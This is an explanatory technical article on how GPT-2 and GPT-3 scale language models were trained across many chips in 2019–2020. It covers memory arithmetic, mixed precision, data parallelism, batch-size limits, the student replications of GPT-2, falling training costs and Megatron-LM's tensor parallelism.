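# Training and running GPT-2 and GPT-3 scale language models across many machines, 2019–2020

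## Why a large language model does not fit on one machine

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers it uses to compute a prediction from the input. The AI company OpenAI introduced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. Over those two years the largest models outgrew first a single chip and then a single server, and engineers had to work out how to spread one network over hundreds or thousands of processors.

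Limits on memory and time both forced teams to split large language models across machines. During training, a chip must hold the weights and several other sets of numbers that take up many times more room than the weights. Training must also finish within weeks, because a team that waits a year for each result has little chance to correct its mistakes. A model of about a billion parameters, the worked example below, was roughly the largest that one chip of the period could hold.

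### One training step

Training is a loop, and OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes each step. A step begins with the forward pass, in which the chip sends a batch of examples, which for a language model are stretches of text, through the network's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by large matrices of weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how badly those probabilities matched the text.

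The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient depends on the value that the weight multiplied in the forward pass, so the chip has to store the activations or recompute them.

Finally, a rule called the optimizer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam was the usual optimizer for these models. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance), and uses them to set how far the weight moves. These averages are called the optimizer state. The chip then discards the gradients and loads the next batch.

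A full training run takes several hundred thousand steps. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2019) trained GPT-2-type models for 300,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, for a total of about 157 billion tokens.

### Where the memory goes

GPT-2's weights take up 3 GB at 2 bytes each. The main chip for this work in 2019 and 2020 was NVIDIA's V100, which had 16 or 32 GB of memory. The V100 is a GPU, a graphics processor that does many calculations in parallel. Yet GPT-2 failed to train on a single 32 GB GPU with the standard software. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft project, itemizes the memory used in training to explain why. Its count assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, which combines 2-byte and 4-byte numbers.

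| What the chip stores | Bytes per parameter | For one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2-byte working copy | 2 | 2 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 GB |
| Weights, 4-byte accurate copy | 4 | 4 GB |
| Adam's momentum | 4 | 4 GB |
| Adam's variance | 4 | 4 GB |
| Total | 16 | 16 GB |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a billion parameters fill a 16 GB V100 before the network processes any tokens. At the same rate, GPT-2 needs 24 GB, eight times the size of its working weights. GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes, about as much memory as 88 of the 32 GB V100s have.

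Activations also take up memory, and unlike the other items they grow with the batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate about 12 numbers for each token, each layer and each unit of the model's width (how many numbers represent a token inside the network). GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens produces about 30 billion numbers, or 60 GB at 2 bytes each.

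Communication buffers and fragmentation also reduce the available memory, though by less. Software often copies all the gradients into one continuous buffer before sending them to other chips, because large messages travel more efficiently. For GPT-2, that buffer can take 6 GB. Memory becomes fragmented as large blocks of data are allocated and freed, until no single gap is big enough for the next request. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw jobs run out of memory with more than 30% of it still free.

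### Stretching a single chip

Mixed precision training stores most numbers with fewer digits, so they take less space and less time to multiply. Neural networks had usually used 4-byte numbers, in a format called fp32. The 2-byte format, fp16, takes half the space but has a much narrower range. Numbers closer to zero than about 0.00000006 become zero, and none can exceed 65,504. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train mostly in fp16 without losing accuracy.

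Their main safeguard is the fp32 copy of the weights in the table above. The optimizer adds its updates to this copy, then makes a fresh fp16 copy for the next forward pass. Without the fp32 copy, small updates would be lost. Near 1, neighbouring fp16 numbers lie about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. Ten thousand such updates should bring the weight to 2, but in fp16 it would stay at 1. When Narang and colleagues left the fp32 copy out of a Mandarin speech model, its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms. With the copy, the model matched ordinary training.

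Gradients pose a similar problem because many are so small that fp16 rounds them to zero. Loss scaling fixes this by multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and then dividing the gradients by that factor before the update. One image-detection network would not train in fp16 until Narang and colleagues scaled its loss by 8. Current software adjusts the factor during training, raising it while steps succeed and lowering it when a number overflows (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Google's chips avoided the problem by using another 2-byte format, bf16, which covers the same range as fp32 with fewer digits.

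Mixed precision halves the memory for activations and makes the arithmetic much faster, but it doesn't reduce the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state. Training entirely in fp32 with Adam takes 4 bytes each for the weights, gradients, momentum and variance, which is also 16 bytes per parameter. Mixed precision saves 2 bytes on each weight and 2 on each gradient, but the extra fp32 copy of the weights takes up those 4 bytes.

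Activation checkpointing reduces the memory needed to store activations. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, proposed discarding most activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. For example, if a network of 100 equal layers is split into ten segments of ten, the chip keeps only the output of each segment. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the chip reruns that segment from the stored output before it, uses the ten recovered sets of activations, and discards them. At most about 20 sets are in memory at any time, instead of 100. In general, the memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Chen and colleagues cut the activations and related storage of a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

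Checkpointing adds one extra forward pass to each training step. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the step takes about a third longer. For GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that checkpointing reduces the memory used by activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB. At 100 billion parameters, the activations for the same batch would again take around 60 GB, even with checkpointing.

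Engineers can also process the batch a few sequences at a time and add up the gradients before making one update. This method, called gradient accumulation, saves activation memory without hurting accuracy, but a single chip still has to process the whole batch. None of these methods reduces the 16 bytes of memory needed per parameter.

### Chips, links and utilisation

Engineers rate a chip in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it can do per second. NVIDIA (2019) gives the V100 a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) on 2-byte matrix multiplication and 15.7 teraFLOP/s on ordinary 4-byte arithmetic (fp32). This eightfold difference is the main reason engineers did not train large models in fp32. The plug-in card version of the V100 peaked at 112 teraFLOP/s on 2-byte matrix multiplication.

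Google used its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). The third generation had similar published specifications to NVIDIA's V100. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists 123 teraFLOP/s in bf16, 32 GiB of memory, and 900 GB/s between that memory and the processor, the same rate as the V100. The two designs differed more in how the chips were connected. Google joined up to 1,024 TPUs into a "pod" on a two-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap round so that every chip has direct links to four neighbours.

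In a GPU cluster, very fast links connect the 8 or 16 GPUs inside each server, or node, and a slower network connects the servers. NVIDIA's DGX-2 server contained sixteen V100s, which exchanged data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. NVIDIA gives the NVLink rate as 300 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions, so each GPU could send at 150 GB/s. Eight network adapters connected the server to other servers, with a combined rate, according to NVIDIA, of 1,600 gigabits per second in both directions, or 100 GB/s each way. If all sixteen GPUs sent data to other servers at once, each would get about 6 GB/s, a twenty-fourth of its rate within the server. Most methods for splitting a model are designed to keep heavy traffic within a server.

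No real job reaches a chip's peak speed, and the share it does reach is called its utilisation. Shoeybi and colleagues fitted a model of 1.2 billion parameters on one V100 and measured 39 teraFLOP/s over the whole training process, which is 30% of peak and which they considered a strong result. Memory speed partly explains the gap. At 900 GB/s, a V100 can load up to 450 billion 2-byte numbers per second, so to run at peak speed it must perform almost 280 operations on each number it loads. Multiplying large matrices comes close to this because it reuses every number many times. Other operations, such as applying a simple function to each activation, leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

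A common rule, used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Training a model with a billion parameters on 157 billion tokens takes 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the measured speed of 39 teraFLOP/s, one V100 would need 280 days, not counting the recomputation that checkpointing adds. Training in a practical amount of time therefore requires many V100s, even if the model fits on one.

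### Data parallelism and all-reduce

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. *Training extremely large neural networks across thousands of GPUs* gives the example of four GPUs and a batch of 1,024 examples. Each GPU computes gradients on 256 examples, then the GPUs average their gradients and each makes the same update to its own copy. Because the copies start with the same weights and receive the same updates, they stay identical, and the result matches what a single chip would compute from the full batch, apart from small rounding differences.

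The averaging step is an all-reduce, an operation that sums numbers held on several chips and leaves the total on every chip. A central machine that collected all the gradients would become a bottleneck, so the usual method arranges the workers in a ring. With four workers, each splits its gradients into four blocks. In each round, every worker receives a block from one neighbor, adds its own values, and passes the sum to the next. After three rounds, each worker holds one block summed across all four workers. Three more rounds copy the finished blocks to every worker, and each worker divides by four to get the average.

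With many workers, each one sends about twice the size of the gradients in total, and receives as much, however many workers there are. Rajbhandari and colleagues use the same count. For a billion parameters the gradients take 2 GB, so each worker sends about 4 GB per step. Inside a DGX-2, at 150 GB/s, this takes 0.03 seconds. Across several servers it depends on how the software plans the traffic:

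- If all sixteen GPUs in each server send their full 4 GB over the network, they share 100 GB/s and need 0.64 seconds.
- If the GPUs in a server first add up their gradients over NVLink, only one combined set has to cross the network. The crossing takes 0.04 seconds, and the whole operation about 0.07.

These are best-case figures that assume every link runs at its rated speed. With a batch of 512 sequences divided among 64 V100s, each GPU processes its 8 sequences in 1.3 seconds at 39 teraFLOP/s. The good plan adds about 5% to that time and the bad one about 50%. Software can avoid some of this delay by averaging the last layers' gradients while the backward pass is still computing those of the earlier layers. With the good plan, 64 GPUs finish the 280-day run in under five days.

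Synchronous data parallelism becomes less efficient as workers are added. Every worker must wait for the slowest before any can update. If 512 GPUs shared the same batch, each would process a single sequence in 0.16 seconds, and the all-reduce would take nearly a third of every step. Adding workers therefore helps only if the batch grows with them.

### Diminishing returns from large batches

A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, but past some size the improvement is too small to justify the extra computation. Each example's gradient is a noisy version of the gradient over all the data. In a small batch the noise dominates, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of training steps. In a very large batch the noise has already averaged out, so doubling the batch roughly doubles the total computation and barely reduces the number of steps. The transition comes roughly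 where noise and signal are equal. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) estimates this point with the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, this is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

They also found a formula for the trade. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given loss and E the number of examples, and let S_min and E_min be the smallest values that either can take. Then

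(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. It follows that a run at some multiple of the critical batch size has these costs:

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to four times that, with four times the chips, makes training 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times the computation.

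McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image, language and game-playing tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. It ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of moments of play in the video game Dota 2. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads and also found extremely large variation between workloads. They found no evidence that large batches make the finished model worse, and attributed earlier reports of such harm largely to unequal tuning. If they are right, an oversized batch wastes money without reducing the model's quality.

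*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* fits the critical batch size, in tokens, as 2 × 10⁸ divided by the loss raised to the power 1/0.21. The critical size therefore grows as the loss falls, and no single batch size is right for the whole run. Early in training, when the loss is around 4, it is only about 270,000 tokens, half the batch that Shoeybi and colleagues used. The paper's fits give a fully trained model of a billion parameters a loss of about 2.3, which raises the critical size to 3.8 million tokens, or about 3,700 sequences. At 8 sequences per GPU, that batch would occupy about 460 V100s.

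Later work relates the critical batch size to the quantity of training data rather than to the loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adopts a rule from Zhang and colleagues in which the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. For 157 billion tokens, the rule gives 4.2 million tokens per batch, which is close to the older estimate, though this is just beyond the range to which the paper applied the rule. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that model size hardly affects the relation between batch size and number of steps. A model ten times larger needs ten times the computation per token, but its size alone does not make ten times as many data-parallel workers useful.

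### Every worker needs the whole model

The harder limit is memory, because data parallelism does not reduce the 16 bytes each worker needs per parameter. Sixty-four workers training a billion-parameter model hold 64 identical copies of the weights and optimizer state, using almost 900 GB to store the same 14 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that plain data parallelism ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, 2 billion would fit, but activations and buffers also take up memory. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already exceeded the 1.4 billion limit.

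A DGX-2 server had 512 GB of memory across its sixteen GPUs, in theory enough for a model with 32 billion parameters if the GPUs stored no duplicate data. GPT-3 needed 2.8 TB, so it would not have fit even then.

Engineers found several ways to split the model. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so every chip computes part of every layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different chips, and each chip passes its activations to the next. Microsoft's ZeRO keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate storage. Each worker stores only its own share of the optimizer state, and optionally of the gradients and weights, and gets the rest from other workers as needed.

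## GPT-2: a model at the limit of a single chip

The largest version of GPT-2 was at the memory limit of one V100, and within months students were training copies of it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described four versions that differ only in depth and width. All are transformers, networks whose layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. OpenAI announced them in February 2019 but released the weights in stages out of concern about misuse.

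| Parameters | Layers | Width | Training memory at 16 bytes per parameter | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | 2.0 GB | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 5.7 GB | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 12.4 GB | August 2019 |
| 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 24.9 GB | November 2019 |

These are the parameter counts from OpenAI's releases. The paper gives slightly lower ones, such as 1,542 million for the largest model.

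### How close the fit was

The three smaller versions of GPT-2 fit on a 16 GB V100. The largest needs about 9 GB more memory than the chip has, before processing any text.

A 32 GB V100 has about 7 GB left after the weights, gradients and optimizer state. At the rate given earlier, a single sequence of 1,024 tokens produces 1.9 GB of activations, so three sequences would almost fill the remaining memory. The gradient buffer alone can take 6 GB. Checkpointing and a smaller buffer let the model fit, but with little memory to spare.

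Shoeybi and colleagues stopped a little short of that point. Their 1.2 billion parameters needed about 19 GB, which left 13 GB for everything else, and the team still used checkpointing after every layer. For larger models, they put roughly a billion parameters on each GPU.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Radford and colleagues published the design of the network, the batch size (512 sequences) and how they collected their training text, WebText. They extracted the text from all 45 million outbound links on the social media site Reddit that had at least 3 karma (net votes from users). After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia articles, about 8 million documents remained, or 40 GB. OpenAI did not release WebText, and Radford and colleagues did not report the chips, the training time or the cost in the paper.

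Those figures come from less formal sources. Synced (2019), citing the news site The Register, reported that the hardware was 256 TPU v3 cores, at $256 an hour, and noted that OpenAI had not specified the duration. The duration comes from the model card for Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl*, which lists 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours and attributes both numbers to one of GPT-2's authors, writing on Reddit.

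The two hardware figures describe the same machine. Google rented out TPU v3s in units of four chips with two cores each, so 32 units contain 256 cores. At $8 per unit per hour, renting all 32 for a week costs about $43,000. Reddit users worked out this estimate from list prices, and nobody has published what OpenAI paid. The estimate also covers only one successful run. In *Ask HN*, sharemywin asked the forum Hacker News what a replication would cost, and one reply suggested, as a guess, multiplying the figure by 10 or 100 to allow for tuning. Radford and colleagues did tune the learning rate of each model by hand.

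OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) puts the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at tens of petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 128 chips in 32 rental units have a combined peak of 15.7 petaFLOP/s, so in a week they could do at most 110 petaFLOP/s-days. At 20 to 30% utilisation they would do 22 to 33, which is consistent with the paper's figure.

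By the same arithmetic, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 20 petaFLOP/s-days are enough to train on roughly 185 billion tokens. WebText contains around 10 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token, so the model would have gone through it about 18 times. A later rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens per parameter, or 31 billion for GPT-2. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, likewise concludes that OpenAI trained on far more data than modern practice would suggest. Radford and colleagues found that the model's predictions on held-out text were still improving when they stopped training, so the repeated passes do not mean that it had memorised WebText.

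### The 2019 copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, finished his copy of GPT-2 by June 2019, about four months after OpenAI's announcement. He describes himself in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) as self-taught, and he had never used TPUs or transformers before. Google lent him a pod of 512 TPU v3 cores, twice as many as OpenAI reportedly used, through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free access to TPUs. Google could interrupt the job at any time. Training took about a week, which would have cost about $86,000 at list price. Leahy himself spent €600–800, mostly on collecting data and testing code, and worked for around 200 hours.

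Much of that time went on Google's software. According to its documentation, a program could combine several separate TPUs by passing in a list of them. Leahy's program crashed when he tried this, and after hours of searching he found in the source code that nobody had implemented the feature. When a model was too big for memory, the only error message was sometimes "Socket Closed". Code that ran on one TPU failed on a pod for reasons he could often find only by trial and error.

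Leahy also ran into the memory limit. Each TPU v3 chip has 32 GB of memory, 16 GB for each of its two cores, and Google's standard software put a full copy of the model on every core. GPT-2's weights, momentum and variance alone take 18.7 GB at 4 bytes per number. Leahy could not fit the model with Adam even in 16-bit precision, and he did not know how OpenAI had managed it. He switched to Adafactor, an optimizer that stores much less. For a matrix of 1,600 by 6,400 weights, Adam stores 10 million variances, one per weight. Adafactor stores one number for each row and column, 8,000 in total, and uses them to estimate the variance of each weight. It can also run without momentum.

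The finished model was much worse than OpenAI's. Leahy reported its scores in his *Addendum*, after OpenAI helped him measure them. The scores are perplexities, which are roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column gives the GPT-2 paper's scores for OpenAI's smallest model.

| Test | Leahy's copy | GPT-2, largest | GPT-2, smallest |
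|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 43.8 | 18.7 | 29.4 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 109.5 | 8.6 | 35.1 |
| Penn Treebank (news text) | 202.3 | 36.5 | 65.9 |

Leahy's copy had twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but scored worse on all three tests. He blamed differences in his training setup. The paper had left him unsure about the learning-rate schedule and about dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. He also had to guess how OpenAI had fed documents to the model. He had missed the problem in his own evaluation because he had let training and test data mix. According to the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, evaluation did not work on TPU pods and users had to disable it. Leahy had planned to publish the model on 1 July but decided not to after discussions with others.

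Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did better a few months later. They too had no experience of language modelling and used free TPUs from Google. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that the training would have cost about $50,000 in the cloud, but do not say how long it took. Their model, released between OpenAI's August and November releases, reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

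The main difference was that Leahy wrote his own code from the paper, while Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code of Grover, a GPT-2-style model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They left Grover's training settings, which had already worked on a similar amount of text, almost unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, dropping near-duplicates and documents of fewer than 128 tokens, and published it as OpenWebText. OpenAI's sample of WebText later showed that the original included documents as short as 40 tokens. Gokaslan and Cohen tried unsuccessfully to reach the GPT-2 team with questions.

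Gokaslan and Cohen, aged 23 and 24, wanted to show that such work did not require a rich laboratory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. Their result supports this with regard to skill, but the computing was still worth tens of thousands of dollars, and both student projects depended on Google to donate it.

OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate the model without its help.

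GPT-2 was replicated quickly largely because it needed only data parallelism. Leahy needed an optimizer that used less memory to fit a full copy of the model on each processor, but he did not have to split the network's layers between chips. The remaining obstacles were computing time and the details that OpenAI had left out of its paper.

### The cost since 2019

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has done most to drive down the price of matching GPT-2. In July 2024 he reproduced the model with llm.c, his own training program. The run took 24 hours on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and cost $672, at $28 an hour (Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). The goal of his next project, nanochat, is to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 language benchmarks, with any design that works. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*,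 reported that a 12-hour run would slightly outperform GPT-2. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, cut this to about three hours and $73. programmerraja, in *Nanochat*, notes that the record fell again in 2026, to 1.65 hours.

| Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 256 TPU v3 cores | 168 | about $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| llm.c, July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 | – |
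| nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 | about $290 | – |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| nanochat, later in 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 | about $40 | 0.2626 |

The last two costs assume $24 an hour. Between 2019 and January 2026 the price of training a GPT-2-level model fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and the contribution of each can be roughly estimated.

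Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. An H100 has a peak of about 990 teraFLOP/s in 2-byte arithmetic, eight times that of a V100. The eight-GPU server has a peak of 7.9 petaFLOP/s, half that of the machine OpenAI reportedly used, and rents for about a tenth of the price. A unit of peak computing therefore costs about a fifth of what it did in 2019. The remaining factor of about 110 comes from finishing the job with less peak computing.

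Software that keeps the chips busier can supply only some of that. If OpenAI's run reached 20 to 30% of peak, even perfect utilisation would make it only three to five times as fast, and real jobs still fall far short of perfect utilisation. Schwartz, who trained a full-size GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens, first tuned the 124-million-parameter version until eight H100s processed 3 million tokens per second. By the 6-FLOP rule, that is about 28% of peak, almost the same share as Shoeybi and colleagues measured on a V100 in 2019. Good software has mostly kept utilisation from falling as chips got faster. Flash Attention, for example, reorganises the transformer's attention step so that the chip moves less data to and from memory.

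Most of the remaining saving, at least twentyfold, comes from better training recipes and data, which let a model learn the same amount from fewer operations. Training on less text is an obvious economy, since GPT-2 saw perhaps six times as many tokens as the later rule of thumb recommends. Karpathy also changed the network and the optimizer:

- Three out of every four layers look back over only 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, which saves arithmetic.
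- Extra lookup tables add about 150 million parameters and require almost no arithmetic.
- An optimizer called Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, where Adam treats every weight separately.

A public contest to train the smallest GPT-2 fastest isolates the effect of such changes, because everyone uses eight H100s and must reach the same loss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025, a 19-fold gain. Changing the training data can also help. In March 2026, switching nanochat to a different web text dataset helped cut its training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

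The later nanochat figures give the cost of matching GPT-2's CORE score, but a model that does so may still fall short of GPT-2 on other measures. Thomas has trained small models that predict held-out text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but do worse after he fine-tunes them to follow instructions. He suspects that the extra data in OpenAI's training is the reason.

AI agents now find some of these savings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites speed-ups that agents have made to nanochat as evidence on how much AI can accelerate AI research.

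## Megatron-LM: splitting each layer across the chips of one server

In 2019, training a model much larger than GPT-2 required splitting it across GPUs, because one V100 could hold little more than a billion parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues used tensor parallelism, which divides the matrices inside each layer among the GPUs of a single server. With their program, Megatron-LM, they trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, splitting each copy across eight GPUs.

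Megatron-LM added a few communication steps to an ordinary model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. Google's tools for splitting models, by contrast, required engineers to rewrite the model and relied on special compilers.

### Splitting the feed-forward block

Each layer of a transformer contains two blocks. The attention block lets tokens exchange information, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

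Y = GeLU(XA)

Z = YB

X has one row per token and as many columns as the model's width, which is 3,072 in the largest model. A widens each row to 12,288 numbers, and B narrows it back to 3,072. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. It is nonlinear, so GeLU(a + b) generally differs from GeLU(a) + GeLU(b).

Suppose two GPUs share the work. Engineers could cut A horizontally and give each GPU half of its rows. Matrix multiplication pairs the columns of X with the rows of A, so each GPU would also take the matching half of X's columns. The product then becomes a sum:

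XA = X₁A₁ + X₂A₂

Each GPU can compute only one of the two terms, so neither has the final value of any number in XA. GeLU must be applied to the final values, so the GPUs would have to stop and add their terms in an all-reduce before continuing.

Cutting A vertically avoids this. Each GPU takes half of A's columns and the whole of X, and the product falls into two separate pieces:

XA = [XA₁, XA₂]

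Each GPU now has the final values for half of the columns. It applies GeLU to them without waiting for the other GPU, which gives Y₁ on one GPU and Y₂ on the other.

For the second multiplication, the rows of B must pair with the columns of Y. GPU 1 already holds the first half of those columns, so it needs only the first half of B's rows. Cutting B horizontally therefore gives

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

Each GPU again has one term of a sum, and an all-reduce adds the terms. The block needs only this one all-reduce in the forward pass. Cutting B vertically instead would require each GPU to have all of Y, so the GPUs would have to exchange their halves first.

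### An example with two GPUs

Take a single token and a width of two, with X = [1, 2]. Let the rows of A be [3, 1] and [−1, 1], and the rows of B be [2, 1] and [1, 1]. On one GPU, XA is [1, 3], GeLU turns this into [0.84, 3.00], and multiplying by B gives [4.68, 3.84]. Two GPUs reach the same answer as follows:

| Step | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A that it holds | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |
| X times that column | 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1 | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 |
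| After GeLU | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Row of B that it holds | [2, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Its term of the sum | [1.68, 0.84] | [3.00, 3.00] |
| After the all-reduce | [4.68, 3.84] | [4.68, 3.84] |

With a horizontal cut of A, GPU 1 would compute 1 × [3, 1] = [3, 1] and GPU 2 would compute 2 × [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. These add up to the correct [1, 3]. But if each GPU applied GeLU before adding, the first number would be 3.00 − 0.05 = 2.95 instead of 0.84.

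The backward pass also needs one all-reduce, at the block's input. Both GPUs used the same X, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients they compute. The GPUs do not have to communicate to get the gradient for Z, because Z is the sum of their outputs and the gradient of the loss is the same for both terms. Each GPU can then compute the gradients for its own parts of A and B from numbers it already holds.

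Shoeybi and colleagues implemented these rules as two operators, each only a few lines of code. The operator f does nothing in the forward pass and performs an all-reduce in the backward pass, and g does the reverse.

### Dividing the attention heads

In the attention block, the model multiplies each token's row by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and takes in more of a value the more closely its key matches the query. A fourth matrix then mixes the results.

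The model runs several such comparisons, called attention heads, side by side, each on its own slice of the queries, keys and values. The heads do not interact until the fourth matrix combines their outputs. Shoeybi and colleagues cut the first three matrices vertically, so that each GPU holds complete heads, and the fourth horizontally. Their 8.3-billion-parameter language model had 24 heads, so each of the eight GPUs computed three.

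For the attention block, as for the feed-forward block, the GPUs perform one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, so a whole layer needs two in each pass.

The GPUs still exchange a lot of data. With a batch of 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each all-reduce in the 8.3-billion-parameter model adds up 25 million numbers, or 50 MB at 2 bytes each. The model has 72 layers, so one training step takes 288 all-reduces, and each GPU sends about 25 GB. Over NVLink, at 150 GB/s in each direction, that takes 0.17 seconds. The step's arithmetic takes about 1.3 seconds if each GPU runs at 39 teraFLOP/s, so the all-reduces add at least 13% to that time.

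The same method would be impractically slow between servers on this hardware. If the eight GPUs were in eight busy servers and each got about 6 GB/s, the all-reduces would take four seconds, three times as long as the arithmetic.

### The vocabulary table and the loss

Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in a table with one column of weights per vocabulary entry. After the last layer, it uses the same table to score every entry as a candidate for the next token. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, the table has 157 million weights and would take up 2.5 GB on each GPU during training if every GPU kept a full copy.

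Shoeybi and colleagues split the embedding table by vocabulary entry. Matrix multiplication runs more efficiently when each GPU's share is a multiple of 128, so they padded GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries with unused ones to 51,200, giving each of eight GPUs 6,400. At the input, each GPU looks up only the tokens in its own share, and an all-reduce combines the results.

The output is harder because there are so many scores, called logits. Eight sequences of 1,024 tokens produce 419 million of them, or 0.8 GB. A simple program would collect all the logits on every GPU and then compute the loss.

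Megatron-LM computes the loss without moving the logits between GPUs. The loss for one token depends only on the score of the correct next token and a total over the whole vocabulary. Each GPU adds up its own part of the total, and the GPUs then combine these partial totals, so they exchange a few numbers per token instead of 51,200.

### Duplicated layers and random numbers

A transformer also has small operations between the blocks. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token to a standard average and spread. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Dropout zeroes some of the numbers at random.

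Every GPU in the group repeats this small calculation on the same data, because having one GPU do it and broadcast the results would add communication. Each GPU keeps its own copy of the layer-normalisation weights, and the copies receive identical updates, so the GPUs never have to compare them.

Dropout makes this harder because it depends on random numbers. When it acts on data that every GPU has a copy of, the GPUs must all drop the same values, or their copies will differ. Shoeybi and colleagues gave all the GPUs in a group the same starting seed for these steps. Inside the attention block, each GPU works on different heads and should drop different values, so they gave each GPU a second random-number generator with its own seed. A mistake here would be hard to find, because the program would keep running and train a slightly wrong model.

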